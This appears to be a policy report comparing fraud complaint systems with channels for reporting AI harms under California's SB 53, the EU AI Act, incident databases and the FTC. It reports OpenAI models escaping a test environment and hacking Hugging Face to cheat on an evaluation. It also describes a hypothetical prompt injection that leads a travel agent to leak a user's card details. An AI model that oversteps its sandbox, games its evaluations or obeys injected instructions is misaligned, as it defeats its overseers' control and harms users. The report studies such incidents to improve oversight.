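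MIT's figures show how hard such changes are to interpret. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 3% of incidents in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" risk level and 35% in "high risk". The figures are now 5% and 26%. The mix of incidents may have changed, since the database keeps growing, but the method of classifying them may have changed too. The severity scale now has 13 types of harm instead of 10, and MIT's domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains, although the AI Incident Database still describes it as having 23.

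The best remedy is to keep the original reports and sort all of them again whenever the categories change. The MIT AI Risk Repository can do this because the AI Incident Database keeps the original reports. In the repository's classification, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Since the same software classified every year's incidents, a change of categories cannot explain the rise, but a change in what people chose to submit could.

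Grosz and Raval did the same with FTC complaints, but this works only while the narratives exist, and the FTC deletes its reports after about five years. An agency that has to delete its reports could first sort a sample under both the old and new categories, then use the differences to estimate how to adjust the earlier totals.

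## Do complaints lead to enforcement?

Most fraud complaints never lead to an investigation. A useful complaint may point investigators to a target or a witness, help prove a pattern, or identify someone due a refund. A complaint that nobody acts on at first can still be useful years later, if investigators open a case for another reason and search the database for victims.

### How investigators use complaints

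IC3 now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, so its staff need a quick way to find the ones that point to a promising target. In its report for 2019, the FBI described a matrix that an IC3 team had developed with field offices for this purpose.

Combining complaints also shows how much harm one group has done in total, which can give another agency a much stronger reason to act than one victim's loss would. In December 2025, India's Central Bureau of Investigation raided a call centre in Noida, near Delhi, and arrested six people it accused of defrauding more than 600 Americans. According to the FBI, reports to IC3 tied the group to more than $48.7 million in losses, which encouraged the Indian agency to pursue it.

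A shared database makes it easier to find victims, who are potential witnesses. Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that complex scams often have victims in many jurisdictions, so it can be hard to gather enough information for prosecutors to open a case. In November 2025, the FBI's San Diego office and its partners carried out arrests and searches aimed at an alleged network that defrauded older people. IC3 reports had helped the FBI identify more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims, with losses of more than $40 million.

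Complaints can help prove a pattern. A company can dismiss one complaint as a misunderstanding, but it will struggle to explain several hundred about the same sales pitch. Complaints made directly to the company may also show that it knew about the problem. Once a case is over, agencies can use complaint records to help find people to refund, although the records leave out victims who never complained.

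### From 50 complaints to 14,000 victims

GAO describes one case that began with 50 complaints to IC3 about criminals posing as computer technicians. The criminals pretended to make repairs or installed unneeded programs, then billed victims between $300 and $1,500. The complaints led to an FBI investigation and the prosecution of several people who ran the scheme. The scheme was based outside the United States and turned out to have more than 14,000 victims, who lost over $4 million.

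The first 50 complaints therefore came from about 3.6 of every 1,000 victims. Raval found a similar rate, 3.5 complaints per 1,000 victims, in the WinFixer case, another computer security fraud. More of the 14,000 victims may have complained later, though.

The 50 victims lost $300 to $1,500 each, or $15,000 to $75,000 in total. Those losses alone would not have made the complaints look important to the FBI. The case probably stood out because so many people described the same trick. A system that ranked reports by the size of the loss would have put all 50 near the bottom.

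GAO does not explain how the FBI found the other victims. Investigators may have found most of them in the scammers' payment records, since people who never complained would not be in a complaint database.

### How complaints counted against Western Union

GAO does not name the two money transfer companies behind the $700 million in FTC settlements. One was Western Union, which agreed to pay $586 million in January 2017, and the other was almost certainly MoneyGram.

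Western Union pays out money through about 515,000 agents worldwide, many of them shops. Scammers told people to send money to help a relative in trouble or to claim a lottery prize, then collected it from an agent. Some agents were part of the fraud and took a cut.

Many victims complained to Western Union itself. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the company received more than 550,000 complaints between 2004 and 2015 about scam-related transfers totalling more than $630 million. According to the FTC, 146,909 of the complaints were about bogus online purchases and 41,897 were about relatives who supposedly needed money to get out of jail.

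The complaints showed that a small number of agents handled most of the reported fraud. In 2012, Western Union had 17,710 agent locations in Mexico, and just 137 of them accounted for more than 80% of the fraud reported there. Those 137 averaged more than 500 times as much reported fraud per location as the rest. Higher customer traffic probably explains only part of that gap.

In 2004, Western Union's own security staff proposed guidelines that would have automatically suspended any agent that paid out 15 transfers reported as fraud within 120 days. The company did not adopt them. The Justice Department's *Western Union Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Consumer Fraud Violations, Forfeits $586 Million* says the guidelines would have led to action against more than 2,000 agents between 2004 and 2012.

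The complaints mattered legally because they were evidence of what Western Union knew. A company that unwittingly transfers a criminal's money is in a very different legal position from one that keeps doing business with a shop after recording repeated complaints about it. In its agreement with the Justice Department, Western Union admitted aiding and abetting wire fraud and wilfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Prosecutors filed criminal charges but agreed to defer the prosecution while the company met certain conditions.

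The FTC brought a separate civil case, arguing that Western Union's failure to act promptly against fraudulent transfers was itself an unfair business practice. Western Union settled without admitting the charges, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment* (2017).

Complaints were only part of the evidence against Western Union. Authorities in the United States and Canada had charged 39 of its agents with crimes such as fraud and money laundering, and police in other countries had arrested more than 100. The company had also received warnings from the US Secret Service and several foreign governments. A company with the same complaints but without these other warnings might have had a better defence.

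Using complaints as evidence of what a company knew gives companies a reason not to record them. The FTC accused Western Union of failing to record fraud complaints adequately. To address this, the settlement required the company to make complaining easier. An AI developer might likewise be tempted not to record complaints about misuse of its system if they could later show what it knew.

The settlement also made individual complaints more powerful. Western Union must block transfers to anyone reported for fraud, and must refund a fraudulent transfer if it failed to follow its own anti-fraud procedures. The FTC required an independent auditor to monitor the company's compliance for three years.

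### How long refunds take

In a comment on the FTC's announcement, a victim who lost $2,900 wrote that the FBI and the police had said they could do nothing unless the same thing had happened to other people. She later received a letter about the refund process. Other victims wondered whether their letters were another scam, especially because the letters asked for a social security number.

Refunds came slowly. Some of the frauds dated back to 2004, and the Justice Department was still developing a refund process in February 2017. One later distribution came to $153 million, according to the FTC. The FTC told consumers in *Western Union settlement* that scammers had probably received billions of dollars through Western Union. If that is right, the whole settlement would not have covered everyone's losses.

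Refunds cover a small part of what people lose to fraud. The FTC sent consumers $319 million in the 2024 fiscal year, less than 3% of the fraud losses people reported for 2024. The comparison is rough because the refunds were mostly for earlier losses and also covered deceptive practices other than scams. Criminal courts can order offenders to repay victims, but the Justice Department says the chance of full recovery is very low.

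A settlement may not fix the underlying problem either. A 2009 court order required MoneyGram to maintain a comprehensive anti-fraud programme, but the FTC (2018) had to go back to court for a new order.

### How often do complaints lead to arrests?

The best-known estimate is that US arrests for cybercrime in 2016 equalled 0.31% of the 298,728 complaints IC3 received that year. It comes from *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), published by the American think tank Third Way. The number of arrests was itself an estimate.

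| Arrests counted | Number |
|---|---|
| State and local police, for hacking or computer invasion | 581 |
| Secret Service, for cybercrime | 251 |
| FBI field offices, for computer intrusion (assumed from 2014 and 2015) | 49 to 105 |
| Total | 881 to 937 |

Eoyang and colleagues give the total as 871 to 927. Their figures add up to ten more, but this makes almost no difference. The 0.31% is calculated from the top of the range.

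The arrest count is probably too low because, according to GAO, 63% of eligible police agencies did not report their arrests to the FBI that year. If those agencies had made arrests at the same rate as the others, the estimate would roughly double to about 0.6%.

The estimate also compares different kinds of crime. The state and local figure covers only hacking, but many people who complain to IC3 lost money to someone who lied to them without breaking into a computer. Ransomware and other malware made up less than 2% of the complaints in 2016. If police arrested a romance scammer, they would probably record the crime as fraud, so the arrest would not appear in the table.

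In other ways, the 0.31% figure overstates the success of enforcement. An arrest may not lead to a conviction, and police may have found some of the people in the table without any complaint to IC3. Most victims also never report the crime. Allowing for this, Eoyang and colleagues put arrests at about 0.05% of all incidents.

An even bigger problem is that one arrest can deal with many complaints. The six arrests in Noida concerned more than 600 victims, or about 100 per arrest. If every arrest in 2016 had resolved 100 complaints, police would have dealt with 31% of that year's complaints, not 0.31%. The true share is almost certainly lower than 31%, but the ratio of arrests to complaints can't show what it is. This also makes it misleading to compare the 0.31% with the 18% of property crimes that police cleared in 2016, as Eoyang and colleagues do, because the 18% counts solved cases rather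 than people arrested.

FBI conviction figures suggest that a small share of complaints led to enforcement. In 2016, the FBI reported nine convictions from cases it had developed using IC3 data, or one for every 33,000 complaints. It had reported 19 the year before. These figures exclude any convictions that state police or other federal agencies obtained using the same data.

Newer figures have similar limits. The FBI says its work with Indian police led to about 175 arrests in 2025, when IC3 received more than 80,000 complaints about tech support scams and government impersonation. That is about 0.2% of the number of complaints, but the FBI does not say how many complaints the arrests resolved. FBI officials also told GAO that the bureau does not classify prosecutions by whether they involved a scam, so it cannot readily calculate a success rate.

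### Why most complaints go no further

The number of complaints is the most obvious obstacle to enforcement. Even if an agent needed only one day to look into each complaint, IC3's complaints would take almost 3,000 agents working every day of the year.

Small cases are also hard to justify. A district attorney who had prosecuted scams told GAO that federal authorities would generally not take a case involving less than hundreds of thousands of dollars. Local police could take smaller cases, but the district attorney said many areas lack the staff to help victims recover their money.

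The FBI has no fixed threshold or written policy for deciding which complaints to investigate. Officials consider the information in the complaint, any connection to other investigations and the staff available. This flexibility probably helped in the tech support case, since a strict financial minimum could have ruled it out. But victims cannot tell whether their complaint had a chance of being investigated, and outsiders cannot check whether field offices treat similar complaints alike. If the FBI published a threshold, though, scammers could try to stay below it.

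Justice Department officials say the biggest challenge in prosecuting scams is finding out who the scammers are. Many work from call centres abroad, where American police cannot arrest them on their own. The FBI's results in India depended on years of cooperation. Since 2022, more than 1,200 exchanges of information and 27 joint operations have led to more than 475 arrests. A complaint about a scammer in a country without such an arrangement is presumably much less likely to lead to an arrest.

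When scammers are out of easy reach, authorities can sometimes pursue a company that helps them. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* describes the FTC's 2025 settlement with Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary. The FTC said that Paddle had collected payments for alleged tech support scammers in Cyprus. Paddle was easier to pursue than the scammers because it had a business in the United States to protect.

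Authorities can also try to seize the money. In one case, a retailer noticed that scammers were directing people to buy its gift cards and froze the balances before the scammers could transfer them. The Justice Department then went to court to seize the $3.9 million, and victims could apply for a share. This approach can work without anyone identifying the scammers, but only if a company spots the pattern before the scammers spend the money.

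### Action Fraud in Britain

Britain's former reporting service, Action Fraud, shows what can happen when a national system collects far more reports than local police can investigate.

The City of London Police ran Action Fraud, which took fraud reports, and the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which assessed them. The Bureau's software searched for links between reports and scored the reports on how likely an investigation was to succeed. Staff reviewed the more promising reports and sent some to local police forces, usually in the area where the suspect seemed to be. Each force then decided whether to investigate.

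Scoring reports this way makes sense when detectives are scarce, but it favours cases with an identifiable suspect. A report from a victim who had lost her savings could still score low because the scammer had left no useful trace. Even a high score guaranteed only that someone would consider the case. In *Fraud: Time to Choose* (2019), the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that the service victims received varied widely between forces.

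Later that year, an undercover Times reporter working at Action Fraud's contractor-run call centre found staff mocking victims and misleading them about the chances of an investigation. These failings are separate from a shortage of detectives, because call handlers can be polite and honest about what is likely to happen even though they cannot make the police investigate.

Few cases reached court. The UK's National Audit Office found in *Progress combatting fraud* (2022) that fewer than 5,000 fraud offences led to a charge or court summons in the year to March 2022. By then the authorities had decided to replace Action Fraud, after years of criticism of its technology and its treatment of victims.

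Its replacement, Report Fraud, opened in December 2025, and fraud investigations can take years, so it is too early to judge whether more reports now lead to charges. Better software could help the police find linked reports and pass them on sooner, but it doesn't give local forces more detectives. The new service could therefore improve the reporting experience without greatly increasing the number of investigations.

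### Can complaints change companies without a prosecution?

A complaint can also get results if the company fixes the problem. Meyer says that the CFPB's complaint system has helped more than 12 million people get answers from companies and returned hundreds of millions of dollars to them. Even $900 million would average only $75 per person, so most people presumably received an explanation or a correction rather than a substantial payment. These can still be valuable, since someone with a false debt on her credit report may care more about removing it than about compensation.

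Meyer also describes a couple whose health insurance covered fertility treatment but not the necessary drugs, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. The couple did not know that Maryland's insurance regulator could make their insurer provide the promised cover and fix the problem for other customers, without anyone having to prove a crime.

Meyer's account is advocacy rather than an independent evaluation. The totals also cannot show how many people would have got the same result by complaining only to the company.

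There is better evidence that publishing complaints affects companies. Dou and Roh's *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* compares mortgage applications before and after the CFPB began publishing mortgage complaints. Applications fell more at banks that had received more complaints in the local market, and the effect was stronger where lenders faced more competition. Losing applications gives banks a financial reason to avoid complaints, but it does not show that they treated customers better.

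Haendler and Heimer found in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* that people from poorer areas who complained to the CFPB were less likely to receive money from the company. The gap was larger under the first Trump administration than under the Obama administration, possibly because companies worried less about the CFPB when they expected it to be lenient. If so, a system that forwards complaints to companies still depends on enforcement, even when the regulator does not investigate individual complaints.

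A complaint system can be worth having even if agencies investigate very few reports. Fraud reports help banks freeze stolen money and help agencies warn people who are still sending money to scammers. Other reports become useful only when combined. The 50 complaints about fake technicians uncovered a fraud of more than $4 million, about $80,000 per complaint. If only one complaint in 300 were that useful and the rest achieved nothing, complaints would still help uncover an average of about $270 of fraud each. The one-in-300 rate is hypothetical, the case was unusually successful, and uncovering a fraud does not return the money. But the example shows why the share of complaints that police investigate is a poor measure of the whole collection's value.

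## Where can people report harm from AI now?

In late 2026, someone harmed by an AI system can report the harm to a state government, a public database, the company that built the system, or a consumer agency such as the FTC. California's official channel is open to everyone but covers only rare and extreme events. The public databases accept reports of many more kinds of incident but cannot make anyone act on them. The FTC takes almost any complaint but does not resolve individual cases.

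### California's public channel

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AI safety law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES, to let both developers and members of the public report a "critical safety incident". Any of these events qualifies:

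- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

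A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

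Few common harms from AI would qualify. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can safely combine two medicines, follows its advice and ends up in hospital. He has a bodily injury, but he would have to argue that it came from a loss of control. The law does not define that term, though legislators probably did not mean it to cover a wrong answer to an ordinary question. A grandmother who sends bail money to a criminal using a cloned voice has no bodily injury, and her loss is far below $1 billion.

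Members of the public are also unlikely to see a model deceiving its developer. Employees might, and SB 53 separately bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally.

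### What happens to a report in California

The law sets four minimum requirements for the reporting form:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short, plain description
4. whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Members of the public therefore have to answer a legal question on the form. To explain why an incident qualifies, they need to know the definition and have some idea whether the model was large enough to count. IC3 stopped asking people to choose a crime type because they mostly chose the wrong one, and this question is harder. People outside the company may not know about internal use either. The list doesn't include the name of the model, the reporter's contact details or any evidence, although Cal OES could ask for them.

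By law, Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so it is free to leave every public report unread. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Carnegie Endowment, describes triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Cal OES or the attorney general can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. They must first consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not require anyone to reply to the person who reported the incident.

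Reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The exemption may reassure people who are afraid to come forward, but it also prevents journalists from using that law to obtain the reports.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Reports from the public that nobody reviewed will be missing. Unless Cal OES adds a count of them, readers will not know whether few people reported incidents or officials read few of the reports.

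Developers and members of the public can already submit reports confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES does not say on that page how many reports it has received.

### A hack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

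The most likely reason is that the hack caused no death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The rule on deceiving a developer requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, though it might seem to fit better.

California still took action after OpenAI disclosed the hack itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, then subpoenaed the company for more information about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The case did not depend on mandatory reporting, but it might have if OpenAI had kept quiet.

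OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as well as report them. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider extending the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported.

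The officials' recommendations, published in November, include more incident reporting, but they are not law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If most of them were like the Hugging Face hack, developers probably did not have to report them under SB 53.

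A wider definition would also let the public report more, because the same definition applies to the public and to developers. It would probably be most useful to organisations that an AI model has attacked, since they can find evidence of a break-in on their own computers, but it might not help the man who followed a chatbot's medical advice.

### Company duties and the right to complain

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

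New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version would have covered only incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027 and give large developers 72 hours to report incidents. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The main difference is that large developers in Illinois must undergo annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first for a US state.

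The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of harm. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to one person can be enough, and the definition has no threshold for model size. If the man in the medicine example became seriously ill, his case would fit this definition better than California's. Companies have 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report other serious incidents.

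The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the relevant market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. This is separate from a company's duty to report incidents, which does not give the person harmed a way to report them. Complainants have to allege a breach, which is harder than describing an injury because they may know what happened to them without knowing whether the company did anything unlawful.

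SB 53 also requires frontier developers, when they release a new model, to publish a way for people to contact them. The public can use this to report harm, but the law doesn't specify what developers must do with the messages they receive.

### The voluntary databases

Three public databases cover a much wider range of AI incidents than SB 53 does. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Both it and the AIAAIC Repository take submissions from the public. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds incidents by searching reputable news sources.

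News coverage matters to all three. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so an unpublicised case may not qualify even if the harm was serious. The AI Incident Database also draws mainly on the press, and it publishes a leaderboard of submissions to encourage people to send more.

News reports are a reasonable source of information about dramatic failures, because journalists investigate them and publish details that anyone can check. They are much less useful for small or private harms. Newspapers may cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, but they are unlikely to cover someone who loses a flat because screening software confused her with another tenant.

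Journalists also use the databases, and this can amplify whatever the press already finds interesting. McGregor (2026) mentions in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that The Guardian relied on the AI Incident Database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". The fraud may well have grown that much, but growing press interest would also have added cases to the database.

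Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 and hoped that companies and governments would also collect and share incident records. Eight years later, he writes that they have not done so in the way he hoped. He thinks companies are reluctant because a detailed account of harm could help someone sue them. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, a result that could affect about 2,000 similar lawsuits.

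The fear is understandable, because Western Union's complaint records helped show what it knew about fraud. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would not help outsiders find out what went wrong.

Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents, so they probably hold the largest collections of complaints from the public about AI.

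McGregor says governments have long shared information about security weaknesses, which companies generally accept, but collecting evidence of harm from software is more controversial because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and expand later. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and seek a way to establish federal incident reporting.

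AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database each held fewer than 1,000 incidents in 2024, though both have presumably grown since. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database, and McGregor's account of its work ends with an appeal for donations.

People can submit an incident for inclusion in a public database, where researchers and engineers may learn from it. Its operators cannot order a company to reply, correct a mistake or pay compensation.

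### Do people know where to report?

The best evidence on where people can report harm from AI comes from AI researchers, who ought to find reporting easier than most people do. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Between June and August 2025, they then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security specialists and staff of incident databases.

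The experts tried early versions of a new reporting tool and answered questions about it. Security researchers also used the tool to report real flaws they had found. From these tests, the designers learned where people got stuck, such as on unfamiliar terms or questions with no "unknown" option.

Many of the AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which one to use for a particular flaw. Longpre and colleagues do not say what share. They also did not survey the general public, who probably know no more than the researchers.

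Finding a reporting system can be hard, and many do not accept every kind of harm. Four of the 12 systems accept only reports of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could lead to an incident. The table shows a selection of the systems, including three from cybersecurity: the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), and ATLAS, which is run by the non-profit MITRE.

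| Channel | What people can report | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (content reports) | Safety incidents involving OpenAI systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents involving any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
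| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents involving any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 29 | No |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and all three are in the table. Anonymity could matter to someone reporting an embarrassing chatbot conversation, or to an employee reporting a system at work.

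The forms also miss details that companies need to fix a problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model. For example, people can use Anthropic's Claude on its own website or inside another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A customer using a shop's chatbot may know only her location.

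An organisation that receives a report may not share it with others. Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations to some extent, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw. Someone who finds a problem affecting several chatbots may have to fill in a separate form for each company.

Reporting some harms can put the person reporting at legal risk. If an AI image generator produces sexual images of children, it may be illegal even to possess a copy or submit one as evidence, so a parent who attaches a screenshot to a complaint could break the law. In the comparison, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this, although Google directs people to a separate channel for illegal content.

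### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to let people write one report and send it to several organisations. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the person gets advice on where to report the material and cannot continue with the normal form. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. A person who describes an accidental failure, for example, does not have to answer questions about an attacker. Only six fields are required, but people can fill in up to about 30.

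FLARE-AI then produces a report that people can download without the system storing a copy. They can also send it to AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The software suggests recipients based on the report, so if someone names a model, it can suggest the model's developer. The reports use a standard format that computers can read, which should make them easier to sort and combine.

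The system is a working demonstration, and the researchers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or leads to faster fixes. It also does not prepare reports for specific regulators, such as the EU AI Office.

The FTC's shorter form brought in more complaints but not more visitors. This suggests that FLARE-AI could help people who already want to report a flaw and have found the site, but would do little for people who have never heard of it, unless chatbots or other websites linked to it.

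### Complaints about chatbots at the FTC

Some people already use the fraud system to complain about AI. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints in Consumer Sentinel against AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. FedScoop obtained the complaints through a public records request, and officials removed the complainants' names before releasing them.

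Several of the complaints are ordinary consumer disputes, like those people might have over a phone contract or a gym membership. One customer bought a $100-a-month Claude plan that promised ten times the usual limits, but said that nearly every session stopped after a few responses. Another paid for a year of what seemed to be unlimited use, then reached a limit soon after starting to edit some old writing.

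Other complaints are about what the chatbot said or did. A parent who was talking to ChatGPT after their son's funeral reported that it had admitted making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. One user said that ChatGPT had brought up their name and school weeks after the user had deleted both from its memory. Another accused xAI's chatbot, Grok, of spreading an antisemitic libel.

One person reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. A psychiatrist had to adjust the person's medication. This complaint is hard to classify as an AI incident because the person blamed the harm on losing access to the system rather than on anything it did wrong.

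FedScoop could not verify the complaints, and at least some named the wrong company. For instance, people had confused unrelated cryptocurrency services with xAI. A count of complaints by company would include such mistakes unless someone read the narratives.

FedScoop doesn't say how the FTC categorised the complaints. No form asked specifically about AI, so people presumably had to choose the nearest category or "something else". The total is also a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. Two hundred is tiny compared with the database's roughly 30 million reports, and a collection of complaints against AI developers would leave out someone who complained about a bank's chatbot and named only the bank.

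None of the complaints FedScoop quotes would likely qualify as a critical safety incident in California. The shaking and loss of appetite come closest because they might count as bodily injury, but OpenAI withdrew the model deliberately. The FTC accepts reports about most everyday chatbot problems, which California's AI channel was not designed to take.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

An FTC spokesperson did not tell FedScoop whether the agency was using the chatbot complaints to investigate any AI company.

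The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. In early October, Duball described reports that the inquiry was likely to escalate. Later that month, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios then reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

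None of these accounts says that consumer complaints prompted the inquiry. Some subjects overlap, since one user complained about ChatGPT remembering deleted information and the FTC asked for privacy policies. But investigators could have had other reasons to ask, including the Hugging Face hack, which made news that summer.

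## How do AI incidents differ from fraud?

Evidence from fraud is more useful for predicting who will report AI incidents than for predicting what investigators can do with the reports. This is because AI incidents leave different evidence and usually involve a company that investigators can find.

### People may not know that AI harmed them

Fraud victims often find money missing, but people harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. For example, a bank may use a model to reject a woman's loan application and send her only a short refusal, so she never learns about the model. Even if she found out, she could not tell from her own refusal whether the model was unfair. She would need to know how it treated similar applicants.

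Most harm goes unreported, and harm from hidden AI decisions may be reported even less often than fraud because the people affected may not know a decision was made. Buyers of fraudulent weight-loss products seldom complained, even though they knew what they had bought.

It also weakens the usual remedy, a victimisation survey. The FTC could identify unwitting victims of weight-loss fraud by asking how much weight they had lost. People could report in a survey that a bank had refused them a loan, but few would know whether a model made the decision or got it wrong. The bank should have a record of every applicant, though, so a regulator with access to those records could look for unfair refusals without any complaints. Raval had comparable records for only nine fraud cases.

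### Several companies may share the cause

Suppose a woman asks the assistant in a travel company's app to book a hotel. The assistant is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. A start-up built it on a large developer's model. While comparing hotels, the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions that tell it to send her card details to a stranger, and it does. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

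The developer's model obeyed the instructions, the start-up's filters missed them, and the travel company gave the agent access to her card. An incident can also arise from the interaction of components that each work as expected, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drawing on the views of 23 experts.

According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the EU's AI Act treats such a chain of services as one AI system with one provider and one deployer. Even so, each company in the chain may hold only part of the record.

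The lesson that people should not have to diagnose their own case therefore applies even more strongly to AI than to fraud. The CFPB's method of forwarding each complaint to one company looks weaker for AI, because that company may be unable to explain what happened. The woman would probably complain to the travel company first. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), 81% of consumers who had reported problems with products had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency.

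### Companies hold most of the evidence

Fraud victims often have useful evidence, such as emails, receipts and the account number they sent money to. The woman with the travel assistant has her request and a card statement. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Pustozerova and colleagues add records of the agent's memory and of who delegated each task. The table applies both lists to her case.

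| Record | What it could reveal | What the woman could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including web pages the agent read and its written reasoning | Whether the hidden text changed the agent's plan | Her request and any screenshots |
| System documentation, including the model version and recent changes | Whether an update weakened the safeguards | The name of the app |
| Tool information, including permissions and errors | Whether the agent had access it did not need | Her card statement |
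| Memory and delegation records | Whether someone had tampered with the agent earlier, and whose authority it used | Probably nothing |

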